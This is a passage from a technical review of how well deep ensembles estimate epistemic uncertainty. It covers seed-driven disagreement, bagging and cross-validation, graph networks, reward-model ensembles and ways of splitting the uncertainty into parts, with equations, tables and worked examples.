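Each source of randomness alone produces almost all of the disagreement, so the effects are not additive, and it makes no sense here to attribute separate percentages to starting weights and data order. The same held for a small language model, where pairs of trained models disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the starting weights varied and on 17.4% when all sources did.

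In other experiments, one source mattered more than the other. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights had the larger effect, although data order became more important at higher learning rates. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), fixing the data order alone did not reduce disagreement, but fixing the starting weights as well did. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites another study in which data order had the larger effect. Jordan reproduced the result of Summers and Dinneen but found that it depends on how long training lasts, and notes that Fort and colleagues used a learning rate below the best one. A low learning rate limits how far an unusual batch can move the weights, which may explain why order mattered less in their experiment.

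Results for language models are just as mixed. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on various classification tasks. Only the weights of the new final layer were random, yet they contributed about as much to the variation in performance as data order did. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the two had equal influence on accuracy for out-of-distribution inputs and that neither affected accuracy on familiar ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training a model with 160 million parameters. Data order may have changed this pattern slightly more than starting weights did, but the study did not measure disagreement between predictions. Someone building an ensemble can vary both, since doing so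 takes no extra computation.

### How much disagreement to expect

Networks trained with different seeds usually perform equally well. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when Jordan ranked the runs on half of the test images, the top quarter did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so a run's high score is mostly due to luck with particular images.

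True accuracy varies more between training runs under dataset shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that its standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points for ordinary photographs and 0.26 points for sketches of the same classes, where training had constrained the networks' behaviour less.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that on familiar data, two runs disagree on about as many test inputs as one run gets wrong. They could therefore estimate a network's error rate without test labels, by training it twice.

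They also proved that the rule follows if the runs are calibrated as a group. With two classes, take all the inputs for which a share $q$ of possible runs predicts class one. The group is calibrated if class one is the right answer for a share $q$ of those inputs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

because it can predict class one when class two is right, or the reverse. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with the same probability, since one must predict class one and the other class two.

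The networks of Summers and Dinneen fit the rule well, with an error rate of 10.0% and disagreement of 10.7%. Independent errors would have produced 18.9% disagreement at that accuracy. Random seeds thus generate a bit more than half of that amount, and the runs still share many of their mistakes. The rule also shows why low disagreement is not always a fault, since calibrated runs with few errors rarely disagree. The proof does not explain why the runs are calibrated, and the rule can fail when they are not, as may happen under dataset shift.

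### Why different training data usually don't help

Before deep ensembles, the standard way to make the members of an ensemble differ was bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. To make a resample, one draws $n$ examples from a dataset of $n$, putting each back after drawing it. Some examples come up several times and others never. The probability of never drawing a particular example is

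$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37,$$

so a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. For CIFAR-10, that means roughly 31,600 of the 50,000 training images.

Bagging increases the variance among the members, but it also raises each member's own loss because the member learns from fewer examples. Jiang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would add little variance to an ensemble of neural networks. When two networks trained on the same data but differed in starting weights or data order, their disagreement rate was typically 77% to 100% of their error rate. When they trained on separate halves of the data, it was only moderately higher, at 100% to 111%. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deep ensembles typically had better accuracy and calibration than bagging. Bagging is more useful for linear models, because the members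 would be nearly identical without resampling.

Cross-validation has a similar but milder effect. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on a different 80% of the data, so that every example is used once for testing. nnU-Net, the standard software for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, does this by default and then averages the five networks' predictions. Many researchers use the disagreement among these networks as an uncertainty estimate because the networks are already trained.

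In *Lost in the Folds* (2026), Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues looked at 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation. Ten described their method as a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used cross-validation. The researchers then compared the two methods on three datasets, each with outlines from several human experts. Both methods used five networks and identical settings. The deep ensemble's members all trained on the full training set.

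| Dataset | Overlap with expert outline (folds / deep ensemble) | Calibration error (folds / deep ensemble) | Match with disagreement among experts (folds / deep ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | 84.6 / 85.2 | 19.3 / 16.7 | 54.4 / 54.5 |
| CT scans | 93.5 / 93.6 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 50.3 / 49.2 |
| Retinal photographs | 93.1 / 93.2 | 19.9 / 17.9 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

Higher values are better except for calibration error. The two methods' outlines were about equally accurate, and the deep ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets. Kirscher and colleagues also report that disagreement among its members was better at identifying cases with poor outlines, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. Neither method had a consistent advantage under dataset shift.

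The cross-validation networks matched the experts' disagreement better on two datasets. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that training on different data partly imitates differences of opinion between experts, and they recommend cross-validation for studying ambiguity. However, the test measured total uncertainty, so it gives little evidence about whether the networks' disagreement is epistemic. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of training on different data from the effect of training on 20% less data. Uncertainty about which training set one happened to draw is itself epistemic (the data variability of the next section), so disagreement among cross-validation networks is still meaningful, but it measures something different from disagreement within a deep ensemble.

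### Graph networks that agree from any start

Different seeds do not always lead to different functions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of networks that work on graphs, which consist of nodes connected by edges and can represent molecules or road maps. In the message-passing networks they studied, each layer updates a node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours.

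One task was to predict traffic speeds on a road network from measurements at some of its points. Predicting the same normal distribution everywhere gave an NLL of 1.37. A single graph network had a worse NLL of 2.51 because it was overconfident, and an ensemble of five improved this only to 2.39. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the known points, reached 0.98. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the points with measurements.

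On other datasets, ensembles beat the trivial forecaster but improved little on a single network. Vieira and colleagues measured the improvement as the percentage increase in the probability given to the correct answers. The increase was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a maximum of about 14%. They compare this with about 20% in published results for images. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues correspond to 16% for five members. The tasks differ, but the gap for classification is too large for that to matter much. Ensembles of ten graph networks did no better, and gains under dataset shift remained below 3%.

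Most of the small gain did not come from better uncertainty estimates. For regression, the researchers kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of three datasets, the NLL was almost the same as for the full ensemble. The variance among the members' predictions was well below the noise variance they predicted, so leaving out the variance among members made little difference.

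The networks had nevertheless reached different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into a single network, it generally performed worse than an ordinary member, which would be surprising if the members' weights were close together. Graph networks can thus have weights that are far apart, as the image networks of Fort and colleagues did, and still compute nearly the same function.

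The proposed cause is that message passing smooths predictions across the graph. All members roughly fit the labels at the training nodes, so they agree there. If every member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members cannot move far apart in between. To make this precise, Vieira and colleagues measure the roughness of a set of predictions $z$ by its Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences across edges:

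$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (z_i - z_j)^2 .$$

Suppose that the members fit the training labels exactly and that their average energy is at most $\rho$. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ be the lowest energy of any predictions that fit those labels. The variance among members, summed over all nodes, then satisfies

$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled nodes more closely to the labelled ones.

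For example, three nodes might be connected in a row, with labels 0 and 1 at the ends. A member that predicts $z$ in the middle has energy $z^2 + (1-z)^2$, which has a minimum of 0.5 at $z = 0.5$. Here $\lambda$ is 2 because two edges connect the middle node to labelled nodes. The variance of the members' middle predictions is at most 0.05 if their average energy is at most 0.6, but it can reach 0.5 if rougher predictions raise the average energy to 1.5.

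The explanation also fits the finding that ensembling helped most on a dataset where neighbouring nodes often differ, so a good network cannot smooth too much. But the bound covers only predictions for individual nodes, and the experiments also found little disagreement in predictions for whole molecules. It also doesn't explain how a Bayesian graph network with the same kind of architecture reached an NLL of 1.32 on the traffic data. Something about ordinary training seems to make the members disagree even less than smoothing allows.

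Vieira and colleagues suggest that users could train several graph networks and keep the one that does best on held-out data, since the best single network sometimes matched the ensemble. This advice may not apply to well-trained image classifiers, because Jordan found that the seed that does best on one set of images is barely better than average on another.

### Averages of averages

Disagreement also shrinks when each member is an average. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, considers several deep ensembles, each of which outputs only its averaged prediction. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same value, the average over every network that the training procedure could produce. If the runs are independent, the average of $M$ networks has $1/M$ of the variance of a single network. The variance between 12-member ensembles would therefore be a twelfth of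 the variance between single networks.

The information hasn't vanished, because the mutual information for all the networks splits into two parts:

$$I_{\text{all networks}} = I_{\text{between ensembles}} + I_{\text{within ensembles}} .$$

As ensembles grow, their averaged outputs disagree less with one another. More of the disagreement is then between networks in the same ensemble, where averaging hides it. Kirsch demonstrated this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became gradually worse at distinguishing those photographs from images like the training data.

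Kirsch hypothesizes that a large neural network behaves like an ensemble internally. Its wide layers combine the outputs of many units, which might cancel differences between the units as averaging an ensemble cancels differences between its members. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree even where they should be uncertain.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, while disagreement fell on both digits and pictures of clothing. Yet the wider ensembles became slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because the ranking of inputs by disagreement can improve even while all the disagreement values shrink. Kirsch cites other researchers who found a clear deterioration with similar networks on CIFAR-10.

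In another experiment, Kirsch searched for ten smaller networks inside a single wide one by choosing which units to keep. These disagreed with each other almost as much as ten separately trained full-width networks. This shows that one network can contain varied predictors, but Kirsch designed the search to favour variety, so the result is weak evidence that the original network was averaging such predictors. Kirsch also says the experiments do not prove the hypothesis.

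Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, find that disagreement within ensembles of language models shrinks as a power law of model size. The error due to the models' limited capacity, which disagreement between members cannot reveal, shrinks faster, so the researchers conclude that ensembles capture a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as models get larger. On this account, large models disagree less partly because they have less left to learn, and low disagreement does not necessarily mean that the ensemble has failed.

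### Members that share their pretraining

Engineers pretrain many current networks on a large general dataset, then fine-tune them on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Pretraining is so expensive that people often make an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times. Each copy starts with the same pretrained weights, so the seed determines only the data order and the starting values of any new weights.

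In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

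The models differed far more in which answers they ranked highest. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 candidate summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. Models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same summaries.

The researchers then used ensembles of five to choose answers. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the same language model without selection.

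| Reward model used for choosing | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

For summaries, different pretraining seeds more than doubled the gain from ensembling. The advantage was smaller for dialogue, where it was not statistically significant when a separate language model did the judging. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally. Pretraining used only part of the available text, and each seed selected a different sample, so some of the extra disagreement may have come from differences in the data.

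Reward models with different pretraining still shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximize the ensemble's score, the summaries became twice as long. In dialogue, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to these features, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem. Such training pushes the language model towards answers unlike those in the preference data, and on these answers the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

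Shared pretraining doesn't always suppress disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained image network on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches, then tested them on the other styles. For most pairs of training and test styles, disagreement still roughly matched the error rate, often more closely than for networks trained from scratch. The exceptions included networks fine-tuned on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

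Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement between language models falls by a power law as the models share a larger fraction of their training before branching. They see this as a limitation of ensembles made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. The result fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training runs can most easily be made to diverge early in training.

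An ensemble can avoid shared pretraining, without the expense of pretraining several models, by combining models that different companies have already trained. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different vendors. The method samples several answers to a question from each model. It treats a model's epistemic uncertainty as high if the model's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the other models' answers. The models share a general type of architecture, but they form a heterogeneous ensemble because their data, starting weights and later training differ.

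## Which part of epistemic uncertainty a deep ensemble captures

Disagreement within a deep ensemble shows how much a prediction depends on the random seed. But a network can also be wrong about something it could have learned because of the particular sample of data it was trained on, or because its architecture and training method lead every run to the same mistake.

### Three sources of error

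Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts:

- procedural variability, the gap between the trained network and the network that would fit the training data best;
- data variability, the gap between that best-fitting network and the one that would be best for the whole population the data came from;
- model uncertainty, the gap between the best network of that kind and the truth.

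They consider model uncertainty negligible in most large networks, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, object that training may not find the true function even if the network could represent it. Learning from limited data requires regularization, which systematically pulls predictions away from the truth. Jiménez and colleagues therefore count all the error that remains after averaging over seeds and training sets as model bias, which depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

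For a network that predicts a quantity, the three parts add up exactly. Let $f$ be the true mean at one input and $\hat f_{D,s}$ the prediction after training on dataset $D$ with seed $s$. Let $\bar f_D$ be the average over seeds for one dataset, and $\bar f$ the average over datasets as well. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_{D,s}-f)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar f-f)^2}_{\text{model bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D(\bar f_D)}_{\text{data variability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat f_{D,s})\big]}_{\text{procedural variability}} .$$

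Suppose the true value is 10 and there are two equally likely datasets. Runs on one dataset predict 11 or 13, and runs on the other predict 13 or 15. The overall average is 13, so the squared bias is 9. The averages for the two datasets are 12 and 14, which have a variance of 1. The predictions within each dataset also have a variance of 1. The squared bias and the two variances add up to 11, which matches the average of the four squared errors (1, 9, 9 and 25).

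A deep ensemble uses only one dataset. Its members might predict 11 and 13, with a variance of 1, but their predictions would not show the other 10 units of expected squared error.

Huang and colleagues show that averaging $M$ members divides procedural variability by $M$ and leaves data variability unchanged. A deep ensemble therefore measures the same part of the error that it reduces. The disagreement among its members describes the uncertainty of a single training run, but as $M$ grows, more of the error left in the averaged prediction comes from the other two parts. In a 2023 note, Huang and colleagues call their paper a preliminary draft and say some of its assumptions are too restrictive, but the result about averaging follows from the law of total variance and doesn't depend on those assumptions.

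### Separating the seed from the data

How much a deep ensemble misses depends on the sizes of the three parts. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates compare procedural and data variability in classifiers. They want to estimate Bayesian epistemic uncertainty, which is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights under the posterior. The posterior is the prior distribution over the weights, updated with the data.

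With two classes and a large dataset, this mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of class one and $v$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, so doubling the data halves the uncertainty. The same variance also counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mutual information is 0.005 nats at $p = 0.5$ and 0.014 nats at $p = 0.9$.

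Jain and Bates use the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would change with a different sample, instead of approximating the posterior. They train several networks, each time giving the training examples new random weights, and compute the mutual information from the networks' predictions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the ratio between this estimate and the Bayesian quantity approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The two agreed closely in a simulation with a simple logistic regression.

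Ordinary bootstrap resampling, as used in bagging, omits some examples. Jain and Bates instead give each example a random weight that is never zero, so every network trains on all the data.

If they train several seeds on each weighted dataset, the estimate splits into two terms. Let $p_{D,s}$ be one network's prediction, $\bar p_D$ the average over seeds for one weighted dataset, and $\bar p$ the average over everything. Then

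$$I_{\text{bootstrap}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p_D)\big]}_{\text{resampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p_D) - \mathbb{E}_s H(p_{D,s})\big]}_{\text{seed term}} .$$

The resampling term estimates data variability, and the seed term estimates procedural variability. The mutual information of a deep ensemble has the same form as the seed term, except that the ensemble's members train on the original, equally weighted data.

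Jain and Bates ran experiments on four tasks. They trained image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They also trained a small network on features that a pretrained network extracted from 900 photographs of skin lesions, and fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on 120,000 news articles. For each task except ImageNet, they used 25 weighted datasets with 25 seeds each, and a deep ensemble of 25 members for comparison. For ImageNet, they used 10 datasets, 10 seeds each and a 10-member ensemble.

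| Task | Slope of resampling term on seed term | Seed term's approximate share of the total | Slope of deep ensemble estimate on seed term | Rank correlation of deep ensemble estimate with seed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 77% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 60% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 73% | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A slope of 0.11 means that the resampling term was typically about 11% as large as the seed term, so the seed term made up about 90% of the total. The deep ensembles also ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the seed term and gave values of similar size.

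The exact shares depend on the method. With ordinary resampling, the slope on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.24, and with only 5% of the training images it was 0.21. The seed term remained larger in every check. Averaging over 10 or 25 seeds leaves some seed noise in the resampling term, so the true slopes are probably a little lower.

Short training may instead have made the seed term larger, if networks disagree more before they are fully trained. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 15 passes through the data and averaged 83% accuracy, whereas networks of the same type can reach about 94% after 200 passes.

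### What the proof assumes

Most importantly, the proof assumes that some set of weights gives exactly the true probabilities for every input. It also assumes that only one set of weights does so, although swapping hidden units in a real network changes the weights without changing any prediction. Finally, it assumes that training comes very close to the best fit. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and that a result about unlimited data may have little bearing on small datasets.

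Under these conditions, the seed also has almost no effect. If only one set of weights is right and training always finds the best fit, two runs on the same data must end up with nearly the same weights, and the resampling term would make up almost the whole estimate. In the experiments, the seed term was larger on all four tasks, meaning that changing the seed altered predictions more than reweighting the data did. This result doesn't depend on the proof, and it shows that these networks were far from meeting the proof's conditions. The proof therefore can't establish that disagreement between seeds approximates Bayesian uncertainty in such networks.

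Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners may reduce uncertainty more by enlarging the ensemble than by collecting data. However, a larger ensemble reduces only the procedural part, while more data can reduce both parts. In experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, procedural variability fell as the training set grew.

### A test with a known answer

The bootstrap approximates new datasets by resampling existing data. Jiménez and colleagues avoided this by generating their own data from a curve with two regions. The left region oscillates quickly and has almost no noise, so it is hard to learn but easy to predict once learned. The right region is smooth and noisy.

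One experiment trained 10 networks on each of 20 separately drawn training sets. The variance across all 200 networks served as the reference for data and procedural variability combined. The experiment compared this reference with the variance in a ten-member deep ensemble and in a bootstrap ensemble whose members each trained on a resample containing 60% of the data.

They repeated the comparison on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. To imitate fresh samples, they divided the trips into 100 separate sets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each.

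| Data | Reference variance | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 training points | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Synthetic, 500 training points | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Taxi trips | 0.0129 | 0.0083 | 0.0082 |

The deep ensemble's estimate was below the reference value every time, by a factor of about six on the smallest dataset. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ensemble not capturing data variability. This explanation fits the taxi results well, where procedural variability was 0.0096, close to the ensemble's 0.0083, and data variability was the remaining 0.0033.

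That explanation is less convincing for the synthetic data. Procedural variability was the larger part at almost every point, so failing to capture data variability is unlikely to account for a sixfold gap on its own. Differences in training may have contributed, because the reference networks trained for 500 passes, while the listed training lengths for the ensembles are 50, 250 and 500 passes.

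The bootstrap ensemble did no better, although it should have captured both parts. Jiménez and colleagues point out that a resample can't contain anything that was missing from the original data. They have the same reservation about the bootstrap estimates of Jain and Bates.

Both papers nevertheless find that a deep ensemble tracks procedural variability, and that this is usually larger than data variability. On the taxi data, the ratio of data to procedural variability was 0.34, close to the slopes of 0.30 for ImageNet and 0.37 for the news articles. Jiménez and colleagues found that the two kinds of variability were strongly correlated across inputs in the synthetic data. A deep ensemble can therefore rank inputs sensibly even when its uncertainty estimates are too low.

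The papers treat model bias differently. Jain and Bates assume that the model family contains the truth, so the seed term is most of what they set out to measure. Jiménez and colleagues count model bias as epistemic uncertainty, so for them the seed term is most of the variance but not necessarily most of the epistemic uncertainty. With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's predictions differed from the true curve by 0.147 on average. The mean squared difference must then be at least 0.022, which is three times the variance among the members. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an ensemble's epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

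### When bias looks like noise

Model bias doesn't simply disappear from an ensemble's output. A network with a variance output learns to predict its typical squared error, whatever the cause of that error. If the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the learned variance is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = (f-\hat f)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

If the true mean is 10 and the noise variance is 1, a network that always predicts 13 learns a variance of 10. An ensemble of such networks would report an aleatoric uncertainty of 10 and an epistemic uncertainty near zero. The total would be right, so the ensemble would pass a calibration check, but the user would wrongly conclude that more data or a better model couldn't help.

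Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern on the left of their synthetic curve. The networks smoothed over the oscillations and modeled the resulting errors as noise, while their predictions largely agreed. With more data, the networks became more confident, even where their predictions were still wrong.

The taxi experiment gives weaker support because its benchmark for the noise variance was itself predicted by five similar networks, trained on all the trips. The deep ensemble's estimate averaged 0.1222, only 0.0004 from the benchmark, although the difference was larger where the model was less accurate. But if those five networks had a bias that more data did not remove, it would have inflated the benchmark too. Detecting such a bias requires independent knowledge of the noise, for example from repeated measurements of the same thing.

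### Members as samples from a posterior

Some researchers give deep ensembles a Bayesian interpretation, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out the assumptions that this requires. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$. The posterior probability of weights $\theta$ given data $D$ then satisfies

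$$-\ln p(\theta\mid D) = -\ln p(D\mid\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The right side is the NLL plus weight decay, which many networks already minimize in training. A training run that reaches a local minimum of this loss has therefore found a peak of the posterior. An ensemble replaces the full posterior with $M$ equally weighted points, one at each peak it has found. Averaging predictions over these points gives the same mean and variance formulas that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use.

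This interpretation is compatible with the finding that ensembles miss data variability, even though a posterior is meant to include all the uncertainty that limited data leave about the weights. In logistic regression, for example, the loss has a single lowest point, so runs with different seeds all reach the same weights, and an ensemble captures only the posterior's peak. The posterior also has a width around that peak, which, with enough data, matches the variation one would see across different training sets.

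Hoffmann and Elster raise this as an objection to ordinary deep ensembles, which they say can significantly understate epistemic uncertainty. They replace each point with a narrow normal distribution over the weights of the network's last layer. They can calculate its width after training, without changing the networks. This adds a term to the epistemic variance that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, and in their numerical examples it could make the uncertainty estimates more reliable.

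The equal weights are also questionable. A Bayesian would weight each peak by the posterior probability around it, whereas an ensemble includes peaks according to how often training reaches them. The members' disagreement therefore depends partly on how training searches, not only on the posterior. An optimizer that always found the highest peak would produce identical members and no disagreement, even though the posterior would be unchanged.

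Methods designed to approximate the posterior more directly had mixed results in the experiments of Jiménez and colleagues. On the taxi data, the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around a single peak, gave a variance of 0.0137, much closer to the reference of 0.0129 than the deep ensemble's 0.0083. With 100 synthetic training points, however, it gave 4.2, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, gave 2.1, against a reference of 0.041. The researchers attribute these high values to poor learning of the curve, so they reflect the difficulty of using these methods more than a flaw in Bayesian uncertainty. Even an exact posterior assumes that the model family is suitable and would not reveal errors shared by every network in it.

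### What different architectures can reveal

Since model bias belongs to a particular architecture and training method, changing them seems a natural way to find it. Suppose an ensemble contains $K$ kinds of network, and the average prediction of kind $k$ differs from the truth by $b_k$. With $\bar b$ as the average of these biases,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k^2 = \bar b^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (b_k-\bar b)^2 .$$

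The last term is the variance among the kinds' predictions, which appears as disagreement, because the truth is the same for all of them and cancels out. The term $\bar b^2$ is the squared error they share, which can't be detected from their disagreement.

The table gives three cases with two kinds of network and a true value of 10.

| Average predictions of the two kinds | Visible as disagreement | Shared squared error |
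|---|---|---|
| 13 and 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 13 and 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 and 13 | 0 | 9 |

Comparing different architectures can therefore expose an error only if some of them don't make it. They are likely to share errors caused by flaws in the data, such as systematically wrong labels. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues differed in something other than the fine-tuning seed but all overrated long answers, so such variation doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

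If large networks can approximate almost any function, the main reason to vary the architecture is to expose errors that training introduces. With limited data and regularization, two architectures may learn different functions even though both could represent the true one. Varying the regularization or the objective might expose these errors just as well.

Disagreement between architectures can also be misleading. If one architecture correctly predicts 10 and another predicts 16, the variance of 9 reflects the choice of a poor ensemble member. Disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty only if each architecture is a plausible model of the data.

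When an ensemble has only one network per architecture, its disagreement mixes differences between architectures with differences between seeds. To separate them, one can train each architecture with several seeds and compare the variance between architectures with the variance within each. A later section examines how much real architectures differ by this measure.

Bias still has to be assessed separately, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend using held-out data or expert knowledge to do so. They also recommend combining several methods, because each captures different parts of the uncertainty.

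### Training members for different shifts

Jiménez and colleagues list dataset shift as another source of epistemic uncertainty, separate from the three above. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) try to represent this source by training each member for a different amount of shift. The members share an architecture and training data but have different objectives, so they form a heterogeneous ensemble.

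Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Their method minimizes the highest average loss that could result if some examples became more common and others rarer. If no example can become more than $1/\delta$ times as common, the worst case puts all the weight on the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest loss. Each member therefore trains on a different number of the highest-loss examples in each batch. With five members and batches of 128, these numbers are 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128, so the last member trains normally.

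The method also measures disagreement differently, starting from the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. All distributions within these limits are treated as plausible and form a credal set. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. With two classes, if the members give the first class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the entropy ranges from 0.325 nats (at 0.9) to 0.673 nats (at 0.6), so the uncertainty is 0.348 nats.

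The researchers trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the ensembles' uncertainty could be used to identify images from five other datasets. Their results for ensembles of five make it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of the credal set.

| Training | Uncertainty score | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, clothing | Average AUROC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
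| Ordinary | Mutual information | 92.4% | 92.3% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Credal set | 93.8% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Different assumed shifts | Mutual information | 95.3% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Different assumed shifts | Credal set | 96.6% | 95.1% | 92.9% |

The new training and the credal set each add a little over one percentage point on average, and their gains nearly add up.

Wang and colleagues argue that the training helps because disagreement now reflects possible shifts as well as random seeds. Their other results only partly support this. When they narrowed the range so that every member used at least 115 of the 128 examples, the average AUROC was still 92.8%, which suggests that the gain doesn't require widely different assumptions about shift. In the ensembles of 20, the new training also raised the members' average accuracy from 94.3% to 95.4%, so better networks may explain part of the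 improvement. The choice of hard examples does seem to matter. With 10% of the training labels wrong, giving extra weight to randomly chosen examples instead lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 92.2% to 88.7%.

The theory behind the method covers only shifts that change how common the existing training examples are. A photograph of a house number isn't a rare kind of CIFAR-10 image, so the theory doesn't explain the method's success at detecting it. A test on hospital tissue images is closer to the intended use. The researchers trained networks to recognize tumours in images from one make of scanner and tested them on images from two others. When the networks could abstain on their most uncertain cases, the new ensemble did better than an ordinary deep ensemble.

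Whether a credal set helps depends on how one measures its uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built credal sets and ordinary averages from the same predictions, using six types of model. Neither approach was consistently better. The difference in entropy, which produced the credal gains in the table, performed worst in all four abstention tests and in both tests of detecting unfamiliar ship images. It did beat mutual information at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, so the credal gains on that dataset may not carry over to other data.

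One weakness of this measure is that it can give very different sets the same score. With two classes, a set that allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 scores 0.693 nats, and so does a set that allows any probability from 0 to 1. The intervals differ in width (0.5 and 1), and the hospital test used this width instead of the difference in entropy.

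## Building ensembles from different architectures and settings, and what they gain

Building a heterogeneous ensemble requires choosing which networks to include, because changing the architecture can make a network less accurate as well as different. A deep ensemble avoids this problem because every run of a good training setup produces a similarly accurate network.

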